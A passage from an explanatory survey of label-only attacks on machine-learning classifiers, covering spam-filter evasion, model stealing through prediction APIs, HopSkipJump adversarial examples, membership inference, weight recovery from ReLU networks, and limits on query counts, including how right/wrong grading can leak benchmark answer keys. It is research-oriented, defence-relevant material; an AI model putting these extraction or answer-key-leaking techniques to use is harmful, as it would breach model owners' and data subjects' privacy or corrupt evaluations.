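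However, spammers don't need the weights to evade a filter. Lowd and Meek gave a method that finds a message the filter accepts, using at most twice the minimum number of word changes. They tested it on two filters trained on 500,000 Hotmail messages. When the attacker could use 1,000 common English words, the median number of queries was about 25,000 for the first filter and 10,000 for the second, and the median result used about 11% more changes than the minimum. The attacker never found a first feature to work from in 16% of runs against the first filter and 28% against the second. Nelson, Rubinstein and colleagues (2012) extended the theory to classifiers where one of the two classes occupies a convex region, again without reconstructing the boundary.

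By 2016, companies were selling predictions online, often with confidence values. In *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs*, Tramèr and colleagues (2016) first copied models using those values, then tested whether withholding them would stop the attack. On two-class linear models, Lowd and Meek's label-only method needed 2,050 queries on average, about 50 times as many as the attack with confidence values.

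They also tried *adaptive retraining*, which needs no geometry. The attacker trains a copy on the labels of random inputs, queries the inputs on which the copy is least certain, and retrains it. The costs below are based on the $0.0001 Amazon charged per prediction at the time.

| Type of model | Average number of label queries | Agreement with the original | Cost at Amazon's price |
|---|---|---|---|
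| Linear, two classes | 827 | Over 99% | $0.08 |
| Linear, several classes | 26,000 | Over 99.9% | $2.60 |
| Support vector machine with a curved boundary | 2,050 | Over 99% | $0.21 |
| Small neural network | 108,200 | 99.2% on test data | $10.82 |

With several classes, the label-only attack needed about 100 times as many queries as the attack with confidence values, but the latter needed very few. Rounding the confidence values protected the models even less than withholding them. Rounding to four or five decimal places made no difference to the attack on multi-class linear models, and even with two places it worked far better than the label-only attack.

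The neural networks were the hardest to copy, although they had only about 1,100 parameters each. Searching near the boundary worked little better than querying random inputs, and Tramèr and colleagues doubted that a larger attack would be cheaper than paying for predictions as an ordinary customer. Later researchers made better use of boundary points on neural networks, including to measure the boundary's direction at a single point and, eventually, to recover a deep network's weights.

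### Measuring a curved boundary

A neural network's boundary is curved, so no fixed number of points determines all of it. But a smooth surface looks nearly flat from close up, and an attacker can measure its *normal* there, which is the direction at right angles to the surface.

Chen, Jordan and Wainwright (2019), in *HopSkipJumpAttack*, estimate it from labels. They use bisection to find a point x near the boundary, then add B small random steps of length δ, each in a random direction u₁, …, u_B. Let φ be +1 if the perturbed input lands on the far side of the boundary and −1 if it doesn't. The estimate is

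g = (1/B) Σ φ(x + δuᵢ)·uᵢ.

Directions that lead across the boundary are added as they are, and the others are reversed first, so every term points at least slightly towards the far side. The sideways parts are random and tend to cancel.

For a flat boundary, the size of the error follows from geometry. In d dimensions, a random direction has an average component of about √(2/(πd)) along the normal, ignoring its sign. The sideways parts average out to a length of about 1/√B. The angle θ between the estimate and the true normal is therefore given by

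tan θ ≈ √(πd / (2B)).

For an image of 784 pixels, estimating the boundary's normal from random steps leaves an error of about 74 degrees after 100 queries, 48 degrees after 1,000, and 16 degrees after 15,680. Bisection with 15,680 queries would locate a flat boundary almost exactly. Random steps are therefore poor for measuring the normal accurately, but good for finding a rough direction with far fewer queries than there are pixels.

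Missing confidence values matter little for a rough estimate. Someone who sees exact confidence values can measure how much of the normal lies along each direction they try, while labels show only the sign of that component. For a flat boundary and B much smaller than d, an attacker with only labels therefore needs about π/2 ≈ 1.6 times as many queries. For 784 pixels, that is about 157 label queries instead of 100 confidence queries, plus the bisection needed to reach the boundary. For a precise estimate, however, 785 confidence queries give the whole direction, while the label-only attacker again needs around 20 bisection steps per dimension.

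Curvature adds a bias that more queries can't remove. Chen and colleagues prove that the cosine of the angle between the average estimate and the true normal is at least

1 − 9L²δ²d² / (8‖∇S‖²).

Here S is the lead of the best rival class over the original one, ∇S is its gradient, which points along the normal, and L limits how quickly the gradient changes. Smaller steps reduce the bias, but steps that are too small all land on the same side, because bisection never reaches the boundary exactly. Chen and colleagues set δ to 1/d of the distance between the boundary point and the original picture, which cancels the d² in the bound. They stop the bisection once the gap is d^(−3/2) of the starting distance, which takes 15 queries for 784 pixels. That gap can still be as large as a typical step's movement towards the boundary, so more steps may land on one side than the other. They correct for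 this by subtracting the average of φ from each term.

HopSkipJump uses these estimates to find the closest input that gets a different label. It moves from the boundary along the estimated normal, bisects back towards the original image, and repeats. It uses 100 random directions in the first round and more in later rounds.

On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, HopSkipJump changed a standard network's label by altering images by a median distance of 0.56 after 1,000 queries and 0.21 after 5,000. The first distance is less than 3 brightness levels out of 255 per pixel value on average. An earlier label-only method needed a distance of 2.78 after 1,000 queries. When the attacker had to produce a particular wrong label, HopSkipJump needed 5,000 to 10,000 queries to match an attack with full access to the network. On the much larger ImageNet pictures, the distance was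 still falling after 25,000 queries. Google's image service allowed 1,800 requests per minute at the time, so 25,000 queries would have taken about 14 minutes.

An owner might try to disrupt this by randomizing some labels, since one wrong answer can send a bisection into the wrong half. *PopSkipJump* (2021) adapts the attack to classifiers with randomized outputs.

### Was this item in the training data?

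An item's distance to the boundary can also help an attacker infer whether the model was trained on it, which is called *membership inference*. For example, if a model was trained only on cancer patients' records, learning that someone's record was among them reveals their diagnosis. Early attacks relied on models being more confident about items they were trained on, so withholding confidence values seemed like a natural defence.

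*Label-Only Membership Inference Attacks* (Choquette-Choo, Tramèr and colleagues, 2020) uses an item's distance from the decision boundary, instead of the model's confidence, to infer whether the item was in the training set. The attack estimates this distance with HopSkipJump and classifies the item as a training item if the distance exceeds a threshold. The attacker chooses the threshold using a *shadow model*, which they train on similar data, so they know which items it was trained on. For inputs unsuited to this search, the attack adds random noise many times and counts how often the label stays correct.

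The simplest label-only attack guesses that an item was in the training data whenever the model labels it correctly. If half of the items are training items, this guess is right with probability ½ + (training accuracy − test accuracy)/2. A useful attack has to beat that accuracy. In the table, random guessing would score 50%.

| Data | Correct labels only | Confidence values | Distance or noise, labels only | Confidence values altered by MemGuard |
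|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 53.2% | 55.7% | 57.8% | 50.0% |
| Hospital records | 73.9% | 84.0% | 80.3% | 50.0% |
| Purchases | 67.1% | 86.1% | 87.4% | 50.0% |
| Locations | 72.1% | 92.6% | 89.2% | 50.0% |
| Census records | 58.7% | 59.9% | 58.7% | 50.0% |

The MemGuard defence alters the confidence values without changing any label. It reduced the confidence attack to chance but had no effect on the label-only attack, which never uses those values. Choquette-Choo and colleagues call this approach *confidence masking*, and note that anyone who receives confidence values can also derive the label from them, so the defence had never provided the security claimed for it.

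On CIFAR-10, the distance attack matched the best confidence attack at about 2,500 queries per item, or 25 cents at a commercial service's prices. With fewer than 100 queries, label-only attacks still beat the simple guess by 4 percentage points. Choquette-Choo and colleagues doubt that limiting queries would help, because an attacker could open several accounts.

These models were easy to attack, however. On CIFAR-100, a similar set of photographs with 100 classes, the distance attack was right 88.0% of the time, but the simple guess was right 83.5% of the time. By the formula above, the 83.5% means that the model was 67 percentage points more accurate on its training data than on new data.

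### Which defences held

Defences that changed the model itself did better, though not all of them worked. *Adversarial regularisation*, which trains the model to fool a simulated membership attack, brought the confidence attack to within 3 points of chance, but label-only attacks still did significantly better. Training on shifted copies of each picture raised test accuracy from 49.7% to 58.7% and weakened the distance attack. But it strengthened an attack that checks whether the model labels shifted copies correctly, because the model had now trained on those copies.

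Only two defences consistently reduced the leak, including for unusual items. One was strong L2 regularisation, which penalises large weights. The other was differential privacy, this time applied to the training records instead of the test questions. Both lowered test accuracy substantially. When Choquette-Choo and colleagues relaxed differential privacy until the model was about as accurate as an undefended one, its privacy parameter ε exceeded 100. At that level, the guarantee gives no practical protection, because it allows one record to change the probability of an outcome by a factor of more than e¹⁰⁰, or about 10⁴³. The best compromise was to start from a model trained on other, non-private data and then apply differential privacy, which reduced the leak with little loss of accuracy.

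*Membership Leakage in Label-Only Exposures* (Li and Zhang, 2021) also reports that its label-only attacks got past most defences unless the owner regularised the model heavily, which could make it much less accurate.

### Fewer queries for each item

Measuring an item's distance to the decision boundary can take thousands of queries, and the result may still be wrong. *Membership inference attack with relative decision boundary distance* (2023) reports that the usual form of HopSkipJump failed to find the shortest distance for more than half of the items. Searching towards each of the other classes first, then continuing with the nearest, fixed this for almost all of them.

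An attacker can also make most of the queries up front. Li and Zhang's *transfer attack* uses the model to label a separate data set, trains a shadow model on those labels, and then runs an ordinary confidence attack on the shadow model. *LoMime* (2026) likewise extracts a copy of the model and tests membership on the copy. On purchase, location and hospital data, the extraction took about as many queries as testing 1% of the training items would, and attacks on the copy came within 1 point of the accuracy of attacks on the original.

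In *OSLO*, Peng, Roh and colleagues (2024) use one query per item, compared with about 6,000 for earlier attacks, and report higher precision. They alter the item using adversarial-example methods that carry over from other models, then check whether the target model's label changes. The labels of training items tend to be harder to change this way.

Some items are far from the decision boundary simply because they are easy to classify, so a large distance alone is weak evidence that an item was in the training data. *Enhanced Label-Only Membership Inference Attacks with Fewer Queries* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2025) therefore compares an item's distance across models. Its attack, DHAttack, moves the item towards an all-white image in 30 equal steps and records where the label changes. It repeats this on 256 shadow models trained without the item and checks whether the distance on the target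 model is unusually large by comparison. It uses equal steps instead of bisection because a straight line may cross a complicated boundary several times, and bisection may not find the first crossing.

They also use a stricter measure of success, the share of training items that an attack identifies when it wrongly flags only 0.1% of other items. On a ResNet-56 network trained on CIFAR-10, DHAttack identified 2.58% with 50 queries per item, while the earlier attacks they tested identified less than 0.2% with up to 11,000. Given 10,000 training items and 10,000 others, DHAttack would correctly flag 258 and wrongly flag 10, and the earlier attacks would correctly flag fewer than 20 with the same 10 mistakes. An attack can therefore have high average accuracy and still be unable to identify any training item with much confidence.

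DHAttack's low query count excludes the 20,000 queries used to label the data for the shadow models. Compared with an older attack that uses 1,000 queries per item, DHAttack uses fewer queries in total only if the attacker tests more than about 20 items.

The attack also depends on the target having overfitted its training data. The ResNet-56 network was 98.7% accurate on its training data and 66.2% on new pictures. Li and colleagues also tested two road-sign classifiers whose accuracy was only 7 and 8 percentage points lower on new pictures. DHAttack identified 0.16% and 0.68% of their training items at the same false-alarm rate. It scored a random training item above a random non-training item only 56% and 57% of the time, where guessing would give 50%.

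## Recovering a neural network's weights from labels alone

The decision boundary of a neural network built from ReLU units consists of flat pieces that meet at sharp bends, although HopSkipJump treats it as a smooth surface. The positions of the bends depend on the weights, so an attacker who finds enough bends can, in principle, calculate the weights. Carlini, Chávez-Saab and colleagues (2024) developed an efficient way to do this from labels alone in *Polynomial Time Cryptanalytic Extraction of Deep Neural Networks in the Hard-Label Setting*, and later papers address problems it left open.

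### Why the boundary bends

A ReLU unit, or *neuron*, computes w·x + b from its inputs x. If the result is positive, the neuron is *on* and outputs that result. Otherwise it is *off* and outputs zero. As long as no neuron switches on or off, the network only multiplies by fixed numbers and adds, so every logit is a linear function of the input. The boundary between two labels is where their logits are equal, so it is flat until a neuron switches. The linear functions then change, and the boundary continues at a new angle.

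A first-layer neuron switches on or off where w·x + b = 0, which is a flat surface. All the bends this neuron causes lie on that surface, so an attacker who locates it knows w and b up to a common factor. The next layer's weights can compensate for the factor's size, but the attacker still needs its sign, which determines the side of the surface where the neuron is on.

The attack has five steps:

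1. Find many bends in the decision boundary.
2. Group the bends that come from the same neuron.
3. Calculate each neuron's weights, up to sign, from its group.
4. Determine the signs.
5. Use the recovered layer to repeat steps 2 to 4 on the next one.

### An example with two neurons

Suppose a network has two inputs, x and y, and two hidden neurons, p = ReLU(x + 2y − 4) and q = ReLU(y). The label depends on t = p + q. It is 0 if t is below 1, 1 if t is between 1 and 2, 2 if t is between 2 and 3, and 3 if t is above 3. Logits of 0, t − 1, 2t − 3 and 3t − 6 produce these labels. The attacker knows there are two hidden neurons, but not their weights.

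The attacker first traces the boundary between labels 0 and 1. From left to right, this boundary runs along y = 1 to (2, 1), then along x + 3y = 5 to (5, 0), then along x + 2y = 5. The other two boundaries have the same shape but lie further out.

| Labels on either side | First bend | Second bend |
|---|---|---|
| 0 and 1 | (2, 1) | (5, 0) |
| 1 and 2 | (0, 2) | (6, 0) |
| 2 and 3 | (−2, 3) | (7, 0) |

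Any two points lie on a line, so two bends don't show that the same neuron caused both. Three bends on one line are much better evidence. Here the first bends all lie on x + 2y = 4, the second bends all lie on y = 0, and no other line contains three bends. One neuron therefore computes a multiple of x + 2y − 4, and the other computes a multiple of y.

The attacker finds the signs by comparing the boundary's normals on the two sides of a bend. A neuron that is off contributes nothing, so the normal on that side can only be a combination of the other neurons' weights. At (2, 1), the normal changes from (0, 1) to (1, 3). The second neuron's weights are proportional to (0, 1), but (1, 3) is not a multiple of them. The first neuron is therefore off to the left of the bend, where x + 2y is below 4. At (5, 0), the normal changes from (1, 3) to (1, 2), which is proportional to the first neuron's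 weights, so the second neuron is off where y is negative.

The attacker can now calculate p and q for any input. In terms of p and q, the three bent boundaries become the straight lines p + q = 1, 2 and 3, which leaves an ordinary linear classifier.

### From two inputs to hundreds

With more inputs, a bend is a surface instead of a point, so each one provides more information. In a network with 784 inputs, the flat pieces of the boundary have 783 dimensions, and two neighbouring pieces meet in a flat surface of 782 dimensions. The attacker finds it like this:

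1. Bisect between two inputs with different labels to find a boundary point.
2. Take a random step away from it and bisect again to find a second boundary point.
3. Follow the line through the two points. It stays on the boundary while the boundary is flat, so the place where it leaves marks a bend.
4. Measure the boundary's normal on each side of the bend.

The last step avoids the curvature error that affects HopSkipJump because the boundary is exactly flat near each point. The attacker can measure the normal v much as Lowd and Meek measured a spam filter's weights. Starting at a boundary point, the attacker moves by a small α along the first axis, then by β along axis i to return to the boundary, which gives vᵢ/v₁ = −α/β. Repeating this for each remaining axis gives the whole normal up to scale.

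The two normals at a bend, v and v′, nearly determine the neuron's weights, w. For a first-layer neuron, the true normals differ by a multiple of w, but the attacker can't learn each normal's length from labels. The attacker therefore knows only that w lies in the plane that v and v′ span, which leaves one unknown angle. A second bend from the same neuron gives another plane that contains w, and the two planes intersect along w. If the bends come from different neurons, the planes almost certainly share no direction in 784 dimensions. Intersecting the planes therefore shows which bends belong to the same neuron and also recovers its weights, and two bends per neuron can be enough.

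In input space, the surface where a deeper neuron switches on or off changes direction wherever a neuron in an earlier layer switches. But once the attacker has recovered the first layer, they can calculate its outputs for any input, and the second layer's surfaces are flat in terms of those outputs. Roughly half of the first layer's neurons are off at any given point. Their outputs are zero there, so a bend at that point gives no information about the weights the second layer applies to them. The attacker therefore needs more bends, at points where other neurons are on.

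Signs are also harder to find in deeper layers. The test from the example works whenever the layer has no more neurons than there are inputs, because the other neurons' weights then can't combine to produce every possible normal. In deeper layers they often can, so Carlini and colleagues follow the boundary away from a bend in both directions and measure how far they get before a neuron in a later layer switches. The next switch tends to come sooner on the side where the target neuron is on, because its output changes as the input moves, which speeds up changes in the later layers. Since this doesn't always hold, they repeat the measurement at many bends and take a vote.

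### From exact logits to labels

Carlini and colleagues credit Eric Baum with proposing the label-only version of this problem in 1991, along with an algorithm that provably learns networks of up to four neurons. Two years later, Blum and Rivest showed that it is NP-complete to decide whether any network of three simple on/off neurons fits a fixed list of inputs and outputs, which shows how much it helps to choose the inputs.

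Most later attacks assumed the attacker sees exact logits. The slope of a logit changes wherever a neuron switches on or off, so these attackers can detect switches anywhere, while a label-only attacker can detect them only on the decision boundary. Jagielski and colleagues recovered networks with one hidden layer, and others extended the approach to deeper networks. A 2020 attack needed relatively few queries but exponential time to find the neurons' signs. An attack presented in 2024 found the signs in polynomial time on a network with about 1.25 million parameters.

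According to *Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2024), the papers that introduced these methods described label-only access as a defence, because the methods depended on logits. The 2024 paper gave the first attack that, in theory, gets past this defence by recovering a functionally equivalent network. It works only for classifiers with two classes. The attacker measures the normal to the decision boundary at many points, guesses which neurons were active at each, and solves the resulting equations for the weights. For a network with n neurons, n + 1 suitable points provide enough equations. Most guesses produce the wrong network, so the attacker discards candidates whose labels disagree with the original's on random inputs.

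The guessing makes the attack extremely slow as the number of neurons grows. Chen and colleagues estimate that it takes about n·2^(n² + n + k) steps for n neurons in k hidden layers. With two hidden layers, that is about 17 million steps for four neurons and 5 × 10³⁴ for ten. They report recovering networks with up to 100,000 parameters within several hours on one processor core, but Carlini and colleagues point out that these networks had at most four hidden neurons. A network with few neurons can still have many parameters if it has many inputs. Carlini and colleagues also describe the number of queries as polynomial, while Chen and colleagues' own estimate contains a factor of 2ⁿ.

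Carlini and colleagues' attack was a large advance because it handles any number of classes and, by their analysis, needs only polynomial time and polynomially many queries. They report recovering 935,370 parameters from a CIFAR-10 network with 832 neurons in four hidden layers. They estimate that the earlier label-only attack would have needed 2²⁵⁶ steps.

However, the sign-recovery code for trained networks had access to the network's internal values, as Ito and colleagues point out, so this experiment was not a complete attack from outside. The code calculated the normals directly and detected every switch without error. A real attacker would have to estimate the normals and detect the switches through queries, and decide whether an apparent bend was real or only measurement error. Large steps along the boundary might miss a switch, while small steps would require far more queries. The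 attacker would also have to repeat the whole procedure at 100 to 1,000 bends per neuron.

Carlini and colleagues later added a demonstration that uses only labels, but on an artificial network with 32 inputs and three hidden layers of 32 neurons. They constructed this network rather than training it, choosing weight vectors at right angles to each other and adjusting the constants so that each neuron was on for about half of the inputs. Ito and colleagues explain that this makes signs much easier to find. When the target neuron is off, the attacker can move along the boundary without changing the later layers until a neuron in an earlier layer switches. So if a neuron in a later layer switches first, the attacker knows immediately that the target neuron is on.

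### Neurons that almost never switch

The polynomial estimate assumes that the attacker can find bends for every neuron fairly easily. In *Is the Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Really Polynomial?*, Ito, Miura and Todo (2025) tested this on ten networks with 20 layers and 256 neurons per hidden layer, five trained on MNIST (handwritten digits) and five on Fashion-MNIST (pictures of clothing). They ran up to a billion random inputs to look for the neuron in each layer that was on least often and the one that was off least often.

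They found that these frequencies fall roughly exponentially with depth. They also searched for a million bends and found that each neuron's share of them was proportional to 2p(1 − p), the chance that the neuron is on for one random input and off for another, where p is the probability that it is on. A neuron that is off for only one input in a million would have about 250,000 times fewer bends than one that is on half the time. If the rarest switches become exponentially rarer with each layer, the number of queries needed to observe them grows exponentially with depth.

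The attacker can safely leave *dead* neurons, which are always off, out of the copy. But neurons that are always on, which Ito and colleagues call *persistent*, affect every later layer. If the attacker can't find a persistent neuron's weights and treats them as zero, the calculation for the next layer uses incorrect inputs.

More data does not remove this error. In one experiment, Ito and colleagues left out a single persistent neuron in the ninth layer and tried to recover the weights of the tenth. As they added bends, the angle between the recovered and true weights shrank at first, then levelled off. The remaining error was smaller in wider networks, but the attacker doesn't control the network's width. Each incorrectly recovered layer also distorts the calculation for the next.

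### Recovering persistent neurons through the next layer

Ito and colleagues' solution, *cross-layer extraction*, uses the fact that a neuron that never switches off is simply a linear function. Suppose a persistent neuron j computes wⱼ·z + bⱼ from the previous layer's outputs z, and a neuron in the next layer multiplies this by a weight aⱼ. If h stands for the outputs of the ordinary neurons in between, and u for the weights on them, the next-layer neuron switches where

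u·h + (Σ aⱼwⱼ)·z + constant = 0,

where the sum runs over the persistent neurons. This surface is flat in terms of h and z together, and the attacker can calculate both. They can therefore recover u and the sum Σ aⱼwⱼ from the next layer's bends, up to a common factor, without ever seeing a persistent neuron switch.

This gives a persistent neuron's weights up to scale if there is only one such neuron, but only mixtures of their weights if there are several. For example, suppose two persistent neurons compute x + 5 and y + 5 for inputs between −1 and 1. One neuron in the next layer might add twice the first to three times the second, giving 2x + 3y + 25, and another might subtract the second from the first, giving x − y. The attacker can recover the directions (2, 3) and (1, −1), but cannot tell that the original neurons used (1, 0) and (0, 1).

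The attacker can still make a working copy. Any linear combination of x and y is also a linear combination of 2x + 3y and x − y, so the attacker can replace the original neurons with the mixtures, leave out the ReLU step, and adjust the next layer's weights and constants. In general, this takes as many independent mixtures as there are persistent neurons. The attacker recovers the *span* of the original weight vectors, which is the set of all their linear combinations.

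The copy is accurate only while the persistent neurons stay on and the dead ones stay off. If there are m such neurons, and each leaves its usual state for at most a fraction ε of inputs, the copy is correct with probability at least 1 − mε, assuming the rest of the recovery is exact. With ten such neurons and an ε of one in a million, that is 99.999%. This bound applies only to inputs from the distribution the attacker used to measure ε. Other inputs might switch the same neurons much more often.

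Grouping bends is also harder. Any two bends pass the test whether or not they belong together, so the attacker has to compare larger sets. For networks trained on MNIST, sets of three bends were enough for layers of 128 or 256 neurons, and sets of four for layers of 64. Ito and colleagues then recovered the span of 1, 2 and 13 persistent neurons in these networks, with an angular error of about 10⁻⁸. The attacker can work out the number of persistent neurons from the data and doesn't need to know it beforehand.

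This does not fully restore the polynomial-time claim in practice. Ito and colleagues call both their attack and the original entirely theoretical, because both assume the attacker can measure bends without error. In a real attack, small numerical errors accumulate from layer to layer.

### Finding signs without extra queries

In September 2026, the same three researchers published an attack that uses only labels from start to finish. Its main improvement is that the attacker finds signs by reusing the normals measured while collecting bends, instead of walking along the boundary.

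If v_off is the normal on the side where a neuron is off, the normal on the other side is

v_on = v_off + c·w,

where w is the neuron's weight vector, translated back to the network's inputs if the neuron is in a deeper layer, and c varies from bend to bend. In high dimensions, v_off is usually almost at right angles to w, because it is a mixture of many other neurons' weights. The normal on the "on" side also contains some of w itself, so it should be less close to a right angle. As c can be positive or negative, the average cosine of the angle between w and the normal is near zero on both sides. But the cosines are more spread out on the "on" side, and the attacker can measure this.

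For trained networks, this comparison needs a correction. Training tends to give many neurons similar weights, which makes some directions common on both sides of a bend, and the earlier layers stretch some directions more than others. The attacker reverses the stretching, then rescales the space so that the other neurons' weights are spread evenly in all directions. The attacker can calculate this correction before knowing those neurons' signs because it doesn't depend on them.

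After this correction, the cosines in a layer of d neurons, about half of them on, should have a variance of about 2/d on the "off" side and 6/d on the "on" side. For d = 128, typical cosines would be 0.13 and 0.22. The attacker takes the difference between the two squared cosines at each bend and averages it over the neuron's bends. If the cosines are independent and normally distributed, N bends separate the two sides by about √N × 4/√80 standard errors, so about 45 bends give a separation of three standard errors.

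Ito and colleagues tested the method on a network with five hidden layers of 128 neurons, trained on MNIST. With 50 bends per neuron, it found 506 of 510 signs correctly in layers two to five. The older method, which was designed to use many more bends, found 337 (66%) with the same 50 per neuron. An additional check, similar to the sign test in the two-neuron example, corrected the new method's four errors. The experiment used exact normals and exact weights for the earlier layers, so it tested only the sign calculation.

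### A complete attack on trained networks

Ito and colleagues ran the full attack on smaller networks, with 16 neurons in each hidden layer. Here they had to estimate everything from labels, and they ran into several problems that don't occur with exact data.

Sometimes a neuron in the previous layer is off at nearly all of the target neuron's bends, so the attacker can't measure the weight between them. Ito and colleagues first search along the target neuron's surface for a place where the earlier neuron is on. If they can't find one, they use cross-layer extraction to get the missing weight from the next layer.

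In other cases, the grouping test accepts bends that don't come from a neuron in the layer under attack. This can happen because deeper layers go through only a few on/off patterns, so bends from a later layer can line up as if they came from the current one. To catch this, the attacker calculates where else the supposed neuron's surface should cross the decision boundary and checks whether the boundary bends there. Flat pieces of the decision boundary can also pass for neurons, so the attacker rejects any candidate whose weights are nearly parallel to one of the measured normals at almost every bend in its group.

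The attacker also does a final check of the signs. If they are all correct, every measured normal should be a combination of the weights of neurons that are on at that point. The attacker counts the normals that break this rule, reverses the sign that reduces the count the most, and repeats until no single reversal reduces it further.

The networks had 784-dimensional inputs and ten classes. The agreement in the table is the share of 100,000 random inputs that the copy and the original labeled identically.

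| Training data | Hidden layers | Bends collected | Queries | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 4 | 20,000 | 5.3 billion | 98.5% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 4 | 20,000 | 5.3 billion | 100.0% |
| MNIST | 6 | 400,000 | 106 billion | 99.9% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 6 | 400,000 | 106 billion | 99.7% |

The attack recovered every neuron that was on for more than 1% of random inputs. With each hidden neuron's weight vector rescaled to length 1, the largest error was less than 0.00001. Calculating the weights and signs took between about two minutes and just over an hour and a half, excluding the time to collect the bends. None of the networks had persistent neurons, so the experiments did not test cross-layer extraction on the problem Ito and colleagues designed it to solve.

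Each pixel of the random inputs was drawn independently from a Gaussian distribution, so the inputs look like static, not digits or clothing. The agreement rates therefore don't show how often the copies would match the originals on real pictures. The very accurate weights suggest that they would match often. But in the six-layer networks, the attack missed a few neurons because they were rarely active on static, and some of these might be active much more often on pictures. The four-layer MNIST network had the lowest agreement, but the attack missed none of its hidden neurons, so numerical errors are the more likely cause of its mismatches.

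### How close this is to a real service

The attacks by Carlini and colleagues and by Ito and colleagues rely on the same assumptions about the target, and most public services would violate at least one of them.

The attacker must be able to submit any real numbers as inputs, including negative ones, but an image service usually accepts only whole brightness levels from 0 to 255. Bisection on a single pixel therefore ends after eight steps, well before the changes are small enough to measure a normal accurately. Rounding doesn't stop attacks such as HopSkipJump, which need only a rough direction, but it is a serious obstacle to recovering weights to five decimal places. Resizing or compressing each picture before classification would interfere similarly.

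The network also has to calculate its outputs very precisely. Chen and colleagues assume 64-bit arithmetic, which keeps about 16 significant digits. Many companies run their models with 16-bit or smaller numbers to save time and memory, and the common 16-bit formats keep only two to four digits. Carlini and colleagues note that extra digits shrink rounding errors exponentially while adding relatively little computing time, but the attacker can add digits only to their own calculations, not to the owner's network.

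The methods are also designed for fully connected ReLU networks, in which each neuron receives input from every neuron in the previous layer. Image classifiers commonly use convolutional layers, which apply the same small set of weights across the whole picture. Convolutional networks with ReLU units also have boundaries made of flat pieces, so a similar attack may be possible, but none of these experiments tested one. Many language models use smooth functions instead of ReLU, so their boundaries have no sharp bends to find.

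The attacker is also assumed to know how many layers and neurons the network has. This is a reasonable assumption for a security test under Kerckhoffs's principle, especially if the design is standard or former employees know it.

Even if a service met all these conditions, the queries would be expensive and slow. At the $0.0001 per prediction that Amazon charged in 2016, the queries for a four-layer network would cost about $530,000, and those for a six-layer network about $10.6 million. At the 1,800 requests per minute that Google's image service once allowed, they would take 5.6 years and 112 years, respectively. These networks have only about 14,000 parameters each. Anyone with the training pictures could train a similar one on a laptop in minutes, so the attack would be worthwhile only for someone who needs the exact weights.

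The small amount of information in each label only partly explains why the attack needs so many queries. A network with 14,000 parameters at 64 bits each holds about 900,000 bits, and a label with ten classes carries up to 3.3 bits, so recovering the network would take at least about 270,000 queries. The attack on the four-layer networks used roughly 20,000 times as many, nearly all of them to collect bends, at about 265,000 queries per bend. Ito and colleagues identify collecting bends with fewer queries as an important direction for future work.

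## How many label queries an attack must make

The attack on four-layer networks used about 20,000 times as many queries as the information in the labels would require, so a better attack might need far fewer. Learning theory sets limits that apply to every possible attack.

The theory's basic tool is the *membership query*, one of several kinds of query used in *Queries and Concept Learning* (Angluin, 1988). A learner names an item and is told whether it belongs to a hidden set. In Angluin's poker example, the set contains every pair of hands in which the first hand beats the second, and the learner works out the rules by asking about particular pairs. For a two-class model, the hidden set contains all the inputs the model labels positive, so a membership query is the same as a hard-label query.

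### Why counting gives too low a number

As in the four-letter password example, distinguishing N possible secrets with yes/no answers takes at least log₂ N queries, but this counting bound can be far below the number actually needed. If a model returns yes for exactly one of 1,024 possible inputs, the bound is 10 queries, but an attacker needs 1,023 in the worst case to find that input.

Angluin proves this by imagining an opponent who hasn't settled on a secret and answers no to every query. Each answer rules out at most one input, and any remaining input could be the positive one, so the attacker can't be sure of the secret until only one is left. The argument holds whatever the attacker's method or computing power. Guessing at random doesn't help. If the owner picked the positive input at random from N candidates, the chance of finding it within q queries is only q/N, and the average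 search takes about N/2 queries.

The same proof works for any set of N possible secrets where each input would get a yes under at most one secret. One example is a rule that checks n yes/no features and accepts only one combination, which gives 2ⁿ possible secrets. Another is a pass/fail test of yes/no questions with a pass mark of 100%. With 100 questions, the counting bound is 100 submissions, but the worst case is 2¹⁰⁰ − 1.

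### Benchmark answers graded right or wrong

Finding the answer to a single benchmark question is also a search for one positive if the server returns only whether a guess is right. With four options, three wrong guesses identify the answer by elimination. If the server marks each question separately, the entrant can guess at every question in each submission, so three submissions reveal the whole answer key, however long the test is.

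Secrecy holds much better when the answer is long and unpredictable. If it is a 20-digit number that the entrant has no way to estimate, a billion guesses have a one in 100 billion chance of finding it. At a million guesses per second, trying every number would take about 3 million years. An exact total for the whole test barely helps, because each submission still tries only one candidate per question. (This is why the Mastermind formula given earlier includes the number of colours as a separate term.)

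The protection depends on all-or-nothing grading. If the server marked each of the 20 digits separately, the entrant could submit twenty 0s, then twenty 1s, and so on up to twenty 8s. Any digit still unconfirmed after these nine submissions would have to be a 9.

A tolerance for rounding has a similar but milder effect. If the answer is a whole number between 1 and 1,000,000 and the server accepts any guess within 1% of it, about 691 well-spaced guesses cover the entire range.

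A long answer can still be easy to guess, because the entrant can try the most likely candidates first, as with hashed answers. The chance of success within q guesses is the sum of the probabilities of the q most likely candidates. If the top three candidates have a 30%, 10% and 5% chance of being correct, three guesses succeed 45% of the time, even if the answer has 20 digits.

### Linear classifiers and the cost of a first example

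Linear classifiers take fewer queries to copy than most models. Describing a linear classifier with d features to within an error of ε takes about d·log₂(1/ε) bits, so a label-only attacker needs at least about that many queries. For 784 pixels and an error of one in a million, this is about 15,600 queries. The bisection attack described earlier used 16,500 for similar precision, so a better attack could not use many fewer.

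However, that attack started with one picture of each label, and finding the first picture with the rarer label can take far more queries than the rest of the attack. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, the possible pictures fill a cube with 2⁷⁸⁴ corners, one for each picture made only of black and white pixels. A linear classifier can label pictures positive near one corner and negative everywhere else, so an attacker who doesn't know the corner has to search for it among 2⁷⁸⁴ possibilities.

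But a copy that always outputs "no" would agree with this classifier on almost every picture. The difficulty therefore matters only if the rare label comes up often enough, or is important enough, that the copy has to get it right.

Diakonikolas, Kane and Ma (2025), in *Active Learning of General Halfspaces*, measure this cost for inputs drawn from a Gaussian distribution. Let p be the share of inputs with the rarer label. They give an efficient method that needs about

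min{1/p, 1/ε} + d

queries, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. The first term pays for finding one example of the rare label. It never exceeds 1/ε, because once the label is rarer than the allowed error, the attacker can ignore it. The second term pays for locating the boundary. With 100 features and a label that occurs once in 1,000 inputs, the sum is 1,100.

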